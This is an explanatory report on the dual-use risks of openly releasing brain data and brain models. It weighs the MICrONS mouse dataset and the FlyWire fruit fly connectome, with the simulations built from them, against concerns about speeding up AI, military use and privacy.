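# Whether to release brain data and computational brain models openly, and the dual-use risks

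## Brain data, brain models and the ways to release them

Neuroscientists put much of their work online for anyone to download, including brain data and computational brain models. Brain data are maps of how nerve cells connect, recordings of those cells' activity, and scans or electrical recordings of people's brains. A computational brain model is a program that imitates some activity of a brain. Researchers build it from a map of the brain's wiring, train it on recordings, or do both.

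Open release lets other laboratories check results and reuse data that cost millions of dollars to gather. But some writers on AI risk fear that brain research will show engineers how to build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Others worry about how armies and advertisers might use the research, or about the privacy of the people scanned. These worries apply to different kinds of material, so the argument has to begin with what data and models a laboratory has.

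### What the data contain

A connectome is a map of which nerve cells (neurons) in a brain, or in a piece of one, connect to which others. Neurons connect at synapses, where one cell passes a signal to the next. Making the map destroys the brain. In the usual procedure, described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's plain-language account of the field.

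Expansion microscopy, the newer method, swells the tissue up to twenty times with a polymer like the absorbent in nappies, so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out the synapses. Electron images are grey, but swollen tissue can be stained with fluorescent dyes that mark particular proteins, so the map can also show each cell's type.

Without such dyes, a wiring map leaves out receptors, ion channels and neuromodulators, which are substances such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave (Jain and Lichtman, *From Pixels to Minds*, 2026). A simulation also needs the strength of each synapse, which anatomy alone does not supply. A connectome also doesn't show how connections change over time. Experimenters can either get a static picture of a full network or follow individual neurons as their connections shift, and *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) uses computer models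 to connect the two kinds of data.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a whole mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain at least 2,000 times as much. No dataset has come near either size. Complete maps exist for a worm with some 300 neurons and for the fruit fly. The map of the male fruit fly's nervous system, published in September 2026, is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The largest finely mapped blocks of mouse and human brain each measure about a cubic millimetre, which is roughly a millionth of a human brain. The mouse block, MICrONS, came from a US programme meant to improve machine learning.

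The finished diagram is tiny compared with the images. The female fly brain on the website FlyWire has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses, and a list of them would fit on a memory stick. Restricting access to the images achieves little once people have copies of that list.

Recordings from living animals capture neurons firing, which dead tissue can't show. Electrodes inserted into the brain record individual electrical pulses to the millisecond, from hundreds to a few thousand cells. Researchers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, by altering the animal's genes so that active neurons glow and recording them through a microscope. This optical method captures only around 20 frames a second, so it misses many individual pulses. An hour of recording at that rate yields about 72 billion numbers, which take up a few hundred gigabytes,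 and the raw video is far larger.

Coverage is still poor. On Schons's figures, recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion readings a second, while recording a million cells at 20 frames a second gives 20 million. Even in the worm, the most complete recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes. Experimenters usually have to hold the animal's head still, and they miss most of the chemical signals between cells. Some of these limits depend on the choice of animal. *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that one leading centre is moving from fruit flies to Danionella, a tiny transparent fish in which scientists can watch the brain at work.

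The scarcest datasets cover both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain. A group from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then scanned the same fish's brain under an electron microscope. Schons estimates that the zebrafish work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

Most human recordings are made from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons work harder, in blocks a few millimetres across that each contain hundreds of thousands of cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and has millisecond timing, but it blurs together signals from wide areas of cortex. Neither method can isolate a single neuron. Electrodes inside the brain can, but they cover only a very small patch and are used only in patients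 who have them for medical reasons. One session produces megabytes or a few gigabytes of data, so the size of a human dataset depends mostly on the number of volunteers. Each file also comes from a person with a medical history, and an anatomical scan includes that person's face.

### Models, and what would count as an emulation

A simulation built from a wiring map turns each neuron into a small formula. In a simple version, the input to neuron *j* is

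*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · *g*ᵢⱼ · *n*ᵢⱼ · *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the activity of each neuron *i* that connects to it, *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between the two, *g*ᵢⱼ is the strength of each synapse, and *s*ᵢ is +1 for a cell that excites its neighbours and −1 for one that quiets them. When the input passes a threshold, neuron *j* fires. The connectome supplies *n*. Everything else has to come from chemistry, recordings or guesswork. In 2024 a Berkeley group fed artificial sugar signals into a fly model of this general type and got activity that roughly matched real flies, with most of the virtual brain silenced. Training can also fill the gaps: in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) the researchers held the fly's wiring fixed and let a computer adjust one strength per connection.

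The other kind of model starts from recordings. Researchers might show a mouse some films, record its neurons, and train an artificial network to reproduce that activity from the same films. They then test the network on films left out of the training. A good score does not prove that the network resembles the brain internally, because many different settings can fit the same recording. Researchers call a model a brain foundation model when it is trained on brain recordings from many people and can be adapted to many tasks.

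Neither kind is yet an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) drew the distinction the field still uses, in which a simulation mimics outward results and an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them. A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of one particular brain, in its entirety, closely enough to behave as that brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

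They also define "whole" as at least 90% of the neurons. A simulation can meet that threshold without reproducing a real brain's wiring. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that ran all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a faithful simulation of a small animal's brain may be several years away. Schons's optimistic guess for a human brain is the late 2040s, give or take decades. He expects the first emulations to be composites of many individuals, so the word "particular" would apply to them only loosely.

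A partial brain emulation is a program that reproduces some part or function of a brain but not the whole. The term also covers the knowledge needed to write such a program. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on AI risk, extends it to a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Almost any good brain model qualifies under a definition this wide, so the term can't be used to separate the worrying models from the rest.

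### Release options

The holder of a dataset or model can release it openly, withhold it, or choose an option in between. The table lists these options from most to least open.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the holder still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain or permissive licence | A copy for any lawful purpose, including sale; a permissive licence usually asks for credit | Almost nothing |
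| Non-commercial licence | A copy, on condition that they do not use it for profit | The right to sue those who break the terms |
| Controlled access | A copy, after the holder approves the applicant and both sign an agreement | Who gets in, and penalties for breach |
| Analysis on the holder's own computers | Results; the data stay where they are | Every query, and the power to stop |
| Delayed release | Nothing until a set date, then any of the above | Everything until that date |
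| Withholding | At most, published findings | Everything |

In the first three rows, outsiders get a copy that no one can reliably recall. A non-commercial licence offers less protection against military use than it seems to, since an army's own research may earn no profit, and it won't stop anyone who ignores the law. Being able to access data is also different from having permission to use it for any purpose. Rivera (2024), in *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*, describes the fly diagram as available for anyone to access, which leaves open what a company may do with it.

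One project can combine several rows, for example public code with gated recordings. A model's makers can publish its learned numbers (open weights), so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Or they can keep the numbers private and let users query the model over the internet (the fourth row).

### Three routes to harm

Research done for a beneficial purpose is dual-use if people can also use it for a harmful one. Brain data could lead to harm in three separate ways.

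One possible effect is faster progress in brain-inspired AI, meaning AI built on principles taken from the brain without copying any individual brain. Sandberg and Bostrom counted this as a benefit in 2008 because partial results would be useful for pattern recognition and AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats it as the main danger. It argues that anyone working towards a whole emulation must first gain partial understanding, that AI developers will use the powerful parts of that understanding, and that uncontrolled AI will therefore arrive sooner. Bain, McCay and Singh (2026), in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, describe a similar path, in which better neurotechnology produces more data, the data improve brain models, and AI researchers borrow from those models. The kind of AI may matter as well as the speed. 80,000 Hours'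 *Whole brain emulation* reports Nick Bostrom's 2014 view that AI modelled partly on the brain is less safe than other forms.

For a single release to contribute to risk by this route, the data must hold something that AI developers lack, somebody must manage to extract it, and it must improve on methods developers already have. The quantity to estimate is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

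Hostile or manipulative use doesn't require advances in general AI. A weapons laboratory might copy an insect's navigation circuit into a small drone. A government or company might tune propaganda with a model that predicts how people's brains respond to words and pictures, or use the model to infer more from a brain recording than the person agreed to reveal. The risk from such a model depends on how well it works on the people it is used on.

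The remaining risk, which fly data do not carry, is harm to the people recorded. Even after names are removed, someone may work out who a participant is (re-identification) and learn of an illness the participant had kept from an employer or insurer.

The release options do not work equally well against all three. Requiring researchers to analyze data on the holder's computers protects the people in a dataset well. It does little to slow brain-inspired AI, because researchers can still write down a general principle of learning in their notes and publish it. Only delaying or withholding release would do much to slow that, and the findings would have to be held back along with the data.

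### The learning algorithm and what it has learned

How much a brain map could speed up AI depends largely on whether it contains the brain's learning algorithm or only what the brain has learned so far. A learning algorithm is the rule by which a brain or an artificial network changes with experience. A file can contain what a brain or network has learned without containing that rule.

Take a toy car that steers by two light sensors. Its network has two connections, with strengths (weights) *w*₁ and *w*₂:

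turn = *w*₁ × left reading + *w*₂ × right reading

After training, the weights are 1 and −1, so the car turns towards the brighter side. The maker publishes those two numbers but no details of the training. Anyone can now use them to build a car that steers towards light.

The maker could have found these weights in more than one way. One possible rule is to add 0.1 × the error × the sensor's reading to each sensor's weight after every attempt. Suppose the weights start at 0.2 and 0.5 and the sensors read 3 and 1. The network computes 1.1 where the right answer is 2, an error of 0.9. The rule raises the first weight by 0.27 to 0.47 and the second by 0.09 to 0.59, and the same readings now give exactly 2. Further attempts with other readings bring the weights to 1 and −1. The maker could also have changed both weights at random and kept every change that brought the car nearer the lamp, ending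 with practically the same two numbers.

The weights don't help someone who wants a car that avoids walls, but the rule would help with that task and perhaps many others.

The brain's counterpart of the rule is plasticity, the changes in connections and cells over time by which it learns. A connectome shows the state those changes had reached when the animal died. Discussing the implications for AI, a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that a snapshot of cortex might in principle reveal what an animal knows, but would help little in finding out how it works out something new. The commenter added that language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

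The comparison with the car is imperfect because brains inherit part of their structure. The fly vision study took its wiring from the connectome and its training method from ordinary machine learning, and its title reports that structure alone supports efficient visual computation. A map may therefore give engineers a useful layout even if it doesn't include the brain's learning rule.

A model's final weights can also contain information about how it was trained. In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), researchers trained programs to predict training settings from the weights of 16,000 small networks, and found most of the information about the optimiser in one group of weights. *WARP* (2026) recovers the approximate mix of a model's training data from its weights. But the 2020 work relied on thousands of networks whose training settings the researchers had chosen, and neuroscience has no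 similar collection of brains with known learning rules.

*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) simulated neuroscience experiments on artificial networks and tried to identify the class of learning rule from measurements taken as the networks learned. This worked with statistics of the weights and also with activity alone, and the paper suggests that repeated recordings of several hundred units might be enough. The weights in real brains can't yet be measured this way. According to *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026), no technology yet shows how the placement of synapses and the pattern of connections change during learning. Recording the activity of several hundred neurons, however, is routine. Nobody has shown that the 2020 result carries over from artificial networks to brains. If it does, a modest set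 of recordings from animals learning a task could reveal more about the brain's learning algorithm than an exabyte of wiring data.

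## The MICrONS mouse dataset, funded to improve machine learning and published openly

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is a good case for checking whether open brain data speeds up AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme to learn from the cortex how to build better machine learning. Its teams recorded and mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, and anyone has been able to download the results since 2021.

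### What IARPA asked for

IARPA met prospective bidders in July 2014, issued its call for proposals on 8 January 2015 and set a deadline of 13 March, according to its official programme page, *MICrONS*. People could recognise an object after seeing a few examples, even through noise and distortion, but software was much worse at this. With intelligence analysts in mind, IARPA hoped to close the gap by "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain".

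Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015) reported that IARPA wanted "a quantum leap in machine learning" and "human-like proficiency" at tasks such as learning a new category from one example, grouping unlabelled examples and picking out the objects in a scene. According to IARPA's archived programme page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, participants would choose the biological questions most likely to advance theories of how the brain computes, answer them by experiment, and use the answers to build ever more capable software. They were to look for the brain's learning rules and its ways of representing and transforming information.

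Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* put the cost of MICrONS at $100 million. The Allen Institute (2016) announced an $18.7 million contract for its part. It was one of three main contractors, with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University, while Sandia National Laboratories and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory did the testing and evaluation. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research* noted that IARPA's call for proposals also covered computer systems to store the finished maps and give access to them. IARPA therefore planned for data sharing from the start, at least among its own teams.

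### Recording and mapping one mouse

The whole dataset comes from one male mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Baylor team operated on 31 mice, all engineered so that their excitatory neurons (the ones that stimulate other cells) glow when active. The team kept eight and chose the best of those for mapping. Over several days in March 2018, they held this mouse's head still above a treadmill and showed videos to his left eye while a microscope recorded activity in his visual cortex through a glass window in his skull.

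The team made 14 scans, each with about 84 minutes of video. For 64 of those minutes the mouse saw ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a computer-generated world, and for the other 20 he saw artificial moving patterns. He saw six of the clips ten times in every scan, which let the researchers check whether a neuron responded consistently. They also tracked his pupil and his running, because both correlate with changes in how the cortex responds. They estimate that they recorded 75,909 neurons across four visual areas.

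The mouse watched passively and had no task to learn, although a diagram in IARPA's summary sheet *MICrONS* (2022) includes "cortical imaging during visual pattern learning" and "biologically informed learning rules". The 2020 simulations described earlier identified learning rules from measurements taken while a network was learning. The MICrONS dataset covers several days of passive viewing followed by a single static map of the wiring, which makes it much less suitable for identifying learning rules.

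Baylor shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians cut the recorded tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. They watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to ruin several sections in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images.

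At Princeton, artificial neural networks aligned the images, traced the outlines of more than 200,000 cells and marked 524 million synapses. The researchers checked the software's synapse detections against 8,611 synapses marked by hand. About 96% of the detections were real, and the software missed about 11% of the real synapses.

The tracing is less even, because software follows dendrites, the branches that receive signals, very well but often loses axons, the thin fibres that carry signals away. By September 2024, people and correction programs had made more than a million edits, but only 1,433 neurons had corrected axons, and some of those axons were only partly extended. That is under 2% of the 84,035 neurons the team had separated from their neighbours. The map therefore reliably shows where signals arrive, but often not which cell sent them.

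Finally, the researchers lined up the recordings with the wiring. They marked 2,934 landmarks visible in both sets of images, mostly cell bodies and the branch points of blood vessels, and calculated how to stretch one set onto the other. The average error was 3.8 micrometres, less than the width of a cell body. Experts used this alignment to match 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods produced the same match for 29,620 neurons, and those matches agreed with the experts' 89% of the time.

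One early result is that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. Bae and colleagues report that this holds across the layers and visual areas in the block.

### Release and terms of use

MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* dates the first public version of the data to 11 June 2021, almost four years before the main papers appeared in *Nature* on 9 April 2025. An update in April 2023 linked the recordings to the wiring, and another in January 2024 added the visual preferences of the matched neurons. The teams have released new versions since then.

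Amazon and Google host the files. The archive on Amazon's servers does not require an Amazon account, according to the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *BossDB Open Neuroimagery Datasets*. MICrONS Explorer's *cortical mm3*, the dataset's main page, asks people to register before they query individual connections, and to accept terms of service before they first open the continually corrected version. Any Google account is enough for that. The recordings database is a 97-gigabyte download, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

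dkNET's *Microns Explorer* (2022), an entry in a registry of research resources, gives the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which is a permissive one. A weapons company or a foreign intelligence service has the same rights as a university, so registration here works as a sign-in and does little to control who gets the data.

### The foundation model of mouse visual cortex

The release also includes a computational brain model. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to any video.

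The network has four parts. One uses the position of the screen and the pupil to work out what the eye was seeing. Another turns running speed and pupil size into a signal of how alert the animal was. The core, which does most of the work, converts the video and that signal into a grid of 512 visual features. The last part, the readout, links the core to individual neurons. For neuron *n* at time *t* it calculates

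*r*ₙ(*t*) = exp(**h**ₙ(*t*) · **w**ₙ + *b*ₙ)

where **h**ₙ(*t*) is the list of 512 feature values at the spot in the scene that the neuron watches, **w**ₙ is how much the neuron cares about each feature, *b*ₙ is a constant, and *r*ₙ(*t*) is the predicted activity.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the smaller parts to new mice. For comparison, they trained a separate network from scratch on each new mouse. They scored both kinds on videos left out of the training:

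score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity ÷ highest correlation a perfect model could reach

The division accounts for noise, since a neuron responds slightly differently to each repeat of the same stimulus. If noise limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.8, and the network reaches 0.6, its score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Networks with the shared core needed less than half an hour of recordings to get every new mouse above a median score of 0.65, while networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The advantage held for kinds of image the core had not been trained on, including flashing dots, drifting stripes and still photographs. Each scan of the MICrONS mouse supplied only about 42 minutes of training data. For that mouse, the shared core raised the median score from between 0.48 and 0.65 to between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the scan.

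The model also learned some anatomy, although Wang and colleagues gave it no wiring data. A simple classifier using only a neuron's 512 weights identified the correct visual area 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified the correct cell type out of 11 in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for guessing. Recordings get noisier deeper in the brain, so the classifier might only have been detecting depth, but when the researchers tested this, the weights improved on predictions made from depth alone. In a companion study, the same weights helped predict which neurons connect, beyond what their closeness would explain.

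Anyone can download the trained model, run it and fit it to recordings from another mouse. MICrONS Explorer also offers 32 gigabytes of the model's output, including each neuron's weights and predicted responses. Neuroscientists can use the model to simulate further experiments on the original mouse, which died in 2018. The model is less obviously useful to AI developers, because it predicts neural activity in a mouse looking at a screen rather than recognising objects or making decisions.

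### Whether AI gained

IARPA reports that in mid-2019 an algorithm based partly on neuroscience beat the best existing software, which the agency counts as the first demonstration that this was possible. It also reports that by the end of the program the teams had delivered pattern-recognition software that was better at handling noise in difficult visual scenes. IARPA's summary doesn't give the size of either gain or name the software that the new algorithms beat.

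Those details matter because engineers have cheaper ways to make software cope with noise. They can add noise to the training images, which is a form of regularisation (methods that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely). A brain-derived method is worth having only if it works better than this or improves on it when the two are combined, and IARPA's summary includes no such comparison. The 2019 result also came two years before the first public release, so it can't have come from outsiders downloading the data.

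Meanwhile, AI developers made progress on one of IARPA's goals in a different way. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 paper, *Language models are few-shot learners*, as an example of the kind of AI that inspired their work. Its title describes much the same ability that IARPA had asked for in 2015, learning from a handful of examples, though with text instead of images. The developers achieved this by training a very large network on a very large amount of text, before any of the cubic millimetre of data was public.

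In MICrONS itself, much of the transfer was from AI to neuroscience. The mouse model is built from standard machine-learning components. When Wang and colleagues added attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, it made little difference with plenty of data and worsened performance with only a few minutes of data. Artificial networks also traced the cells and found the synapses. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive most further progress in understanding such maps, including by estimating the synapse strengths missing from the anatomical data.

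Researchers can test whether brain data improves an AI system by training the same system with and without it. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) did this with human scans in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*. They started with a small network of about 90 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned from some 130,000 hours of video with sound. They then trained a separate version for each of six people, using about 28 hours of fMRI scans recorded while that person watched the sitcom *Friends*. Each version learned to predict activity in the person's superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people read one another's intentions.

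The researchers compared the brain-trained networks with the original, and with a copy given further training on the same episodes but no brain scans. The second comparison is the important one, because further training on a sitcom might itself improve a network's performance on sitcom clips. The brain-trained networks did better than both at detecting sarcasm in clips from sitcoms, even when the researchers removed every clip from *Friends*. They did no better at judging emotion and sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera.

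So the gain remains after a comparison with more video of the same kind, but it is small. Policzer and colleagues describe it in terms of statistical significance (*p* below 0.05 with the *Friends* clips and below 0.01 without them). With only six networks, this mainly shows that they improved fairly consistently, and gives little indication of how much. The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary regularisation. Training a network to predict scrambled scans, or some unrelated signal, might stabilise it in a similar way, and without that test it is hard to attribute the gain to the content of the brain data.

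Policzer and colleagues extended earlier audio studies, which had trained sound-processing networks to predict activity in people's hearing and language areas and reported better results on tasks involving sounds and meaning. Noise was a problem in the *Friends* experiment. The team wanted to use only the parts of the scan that responded reliably across people, but at the usual threshold some participants had no usable data in the target region. They lowered the threshold, which left between 100 and 700 measuring points per person.

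A larger effect could still exist, since Policzer and colleagues tested one modest network on two families of tests, and they recommend trying bigger models and more varied data. But they found a small improvement on a task close to the training material, and they used scans of human brains. That is little evidence that publishing data on a mouse's visual cortex has brought powerful AI closer.

### The decision to publish

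IARPA doesn't explain on its programme page why the data are public. One practical reason is that the map is unfinished. Bae and colleagues say that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon corrections a week, and that each axon needs 100 to 1,000. At those rates, correcting the axons of the remaining 80,000 or so separated neurons would take one person between several hundred and a few thousand years, and no single sponsor is likely to pay for that much manual work.

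Open release lets outside scientists help correct the shared map. MICrONS Explorer's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, under a scheme called the Virtual Observatory of the Cortex, they can request corrections to the cells they care about or learn to make the edits themselves. The US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, pay for the scheme, so a dataset that began as an intelligence project now gets support as a public scientific resource.

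The methods have spread too. Bae and colleagues credit MICrONS tracing and proofreading tools with helping to complete the map of the adult fruit fly's brain. For anyone who fears that brain mapping will eventually lead to dangerous AI, the spread of these tools is probably a greater concern than the mouse data, because better tools make every later map cheaper.

IARPA, an intelligence agency, let rival governments have the same files as its own contractors, which suggests that it saw little advantage in keeping them secret. Its choice doesn't show that the data are safe, because the agency wanted machine learning to improve, and the prospect of faster AI was therefore a reason to share the data with more researchers.

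That inference covers only the brain data and the mouse model. The inventory on MICrONS Explorer does not list the pattern-recognition software that the teams delivered to IARPA, though the programme's scientific papers may describe some of it. An analyst could use that software far sooner than a map of mouse cortex, so whether IARPA released it would be a better test of what the agency was willing to share.

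## The fruit fly wiring diagram and the models built from it

The fruit fly map covers a whole brain, from the cells that bring in tastes and light to the cells that send commands to the muscles, while the MICrONS block is only a small piece of a mouse's brain. If a wiring map alone could give AI developers something new, we should see it first with the fly.

### How FlyWire made the map, and who may use it

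The images come from one adult female fly, and the laboratory that took them released them in 2018. FlyWire, a project at Princeton University, began tracing the neurons the following year. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that correcting the automated tracing took about 33 person-years. Hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories did the work, along with citizen scientists and paid teams. An earlier map of only part of a fly brain had taken 50 person-years.

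The map still has large gaps. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but the team could attach the receiving end of only 44.7% of them to a corrected neuron. Raising that to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 loose fragments. The map includes nearly all strong connections, which have ten or more synapses. Electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, are missing because the images are not sharp enough to show them.

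Any fly laboratory could apply to join while the work was going on, and members saw one another's corrections immediately. In return, they accepted FlyWire's principles, which barred them from sharing information with outsiders. Before publishing on unreleased cells, a member needed the agreement of every laboratory that had identified those cells or made more than 10% of the edits to them. A month without a reply could count as agreement, and an advisory board heard appeals. Once FlyWire published a cell, anyone could use that version with a citation, under a non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC 4.0).

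These rules determine who gets credit, and the principles contain no clause on misuse. The legal status of the images is also unclear. Dorkenwald and colleagues describe them as in the public domain, while FlyWire's *Credits* page lists them under the non-commercial licence. The difference would matter to a company that wanted to build a product.

Dorkenwald and colleagues defend early sharing by citing the Human Genome Project, which released its sequences daily. They argue that large maps take years, and that withholding them until they are finished prevents discoveries in the meantime. Several groups published studies using finished parts of the fly brain while proofreading continued. FlyWire's first widely used public version was a snapshot from 21 March 2023. A simulation built on that snapshot appeared in *Nature* on 2 October 2024, the same day as the map.

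### One firing rule for the whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, describe that simulation, which is the Berkeley fly model mentioned earlier. It contains 127,400 neurons, all following the same rule:

*dv*ᵢ/*dt* = (*u*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*)) / *T*

*du*ᵢ/*dt* = −*u*ᵢ / *τ*

Here *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i*, *V* is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *u*ᵢ is the input still acting on it. Input fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back to rest with a time constant *T* of 20. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Each time neuron *j* fires, it adds to *u*ᵢ the amount

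*w*ⱼᵢ = ±0.275 millivolts × number of synapses from *j* to *i*

The map supplies the synapse counts, and software predicts from the look of the synapses whether the sign is plus (exciting) or minus (quieting).

In the model, a resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. Solving the two equations shows that a sudden input raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the input's size, so roughly 160 synapses must signal together. Most connections in the fly have fewer than ten synapses, so a model neuron fires mainly when many others signal it at once, which is why the wiring pattern matters so much.

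The 0.275 is the only number the researchers tuned. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing cells drove MN9, a neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in. But the wiring also matters. MN9 fired in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths, and in only one of 100 when the researchers shuffled them.

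The harder tests used cells that played no part in the tuning. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the feeding tube. The model had predicted that 11 types would trigger movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Because only 14 types had any effect, predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct. Excluding this screen, 84% were.

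The model also correctly predicted a previously unknown effect of a group of taste cells named Ir94e, which earlier work had linked with attraction to low salt. In the simulation, these cells suppressed feeding on weak sugar but did not stop it on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both results. The model did well on a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae too. The simulations need little computing power, with one second of simulated taste taking about five minutes on a single processor thread.

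Shiu and colleagues acknowledge their model's limitations. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting an idle one does nothing, which is probably why the model was wrong about at least one inhibitory cell type. It also leaves out the shape of neurons, electrical synapses, hunger and neuromodulators. Some results depend on a guess that the transmitter glutamate quiets cells. If it excites them instead, the model no longer predicts that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

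For the question of AI, the most important omission is plasticity. Nothing in the equations changes *w*, so tasting sugar a thousand times leaves the simulated fly unchanged. The map can't supply the missing plasticity. Dorkenwald and colleagues also report high variation between brains in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, with some connections close to random.

### A visual system trained to see motion

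Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took the opposite approach to the missing numbers and trained them. Their wiring came from partial maps made at the Janelia research campus, not from FlyWire. They worked out the typical connections among 64 cell types and repeated the pattern across 721 columns, one for each point in the fly's view. The result has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Apart from the light falling on the eye, each neuron follows

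*τ*ᵢ · *dv*ᵢ/*dt* = −(*v*ᵢ − *V*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *s*ⱼᵢ · *g*ⱼᵢ · *n*ⱼᵢ · max(*v*ⱼ, 0)

The map gives the number of synapses *n*, and studies of gene activity give the sign *s*. Training determines the strength of a single synapse *g*, the resting voltage *V* and the time constant *τ*. Cells of the same type share these values, so there are only 734 of them, compared with more than a million without the map.

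The team gave the network video clips and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small added network could estimate how each part of the scene was moving. They repeated this training 50 times from different starting points, never using recordings from flies, then compared the ten best networks with 26 published studies of real fly neurons. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also picked out the T4 and T5 cells, which are known motion detectors.

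Both the map and the training were necessary. With the real wiring but random values for the other parameters, the network got light and dark right but did badly on the direction of motion. With training but only a rough list of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly. Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. Some of the 50 networks had a T4 cell tuned to downward motion, although the real cell is tuned to upward motion, and their average error on the task was only 0.4% higher than that of the networks with the correct tuning.

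In a side experiment, Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits, mapped their connections, and trained copies using only the map and the task. When each network had 10% of its possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. Adding a noisy estimate of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. So someone who has a map and knows what a circuit is for can recover much of how it works. This makes copying a specific skill, such as motion detection for a small drone, more plausible than discovering a general method of learning.

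The team set the 734 values by backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, and the values stay fixed afterwards. The model omits plasticity, neuromodulation and electrical synapses, which the team leaves to richer models. On the motion task, they report that the trained model did better than the added network alone and better than versions with random values. This shows that the training worked, but not that a network with fly wiring detects motion better than an ordinary vision network.

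### Later models, bodies and AI uses

Both models are free to download, and other groups soon built on them. In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Shiu's equations and showed the simulated eye bars at different angles. Neighbouring neurons responded most strongly to bars at similar angles, as they do in the visual cortex of cats. Shiu's synapse strength, which was tuned on taste, is evidently too low for vision, because the team had to raise it from 0.275 to 1.5 millivolts to get enough activity. Even then, most of the T4 and T5 cells hardly fired, and the team suspects that the motionless bars were too weak a stimulus.

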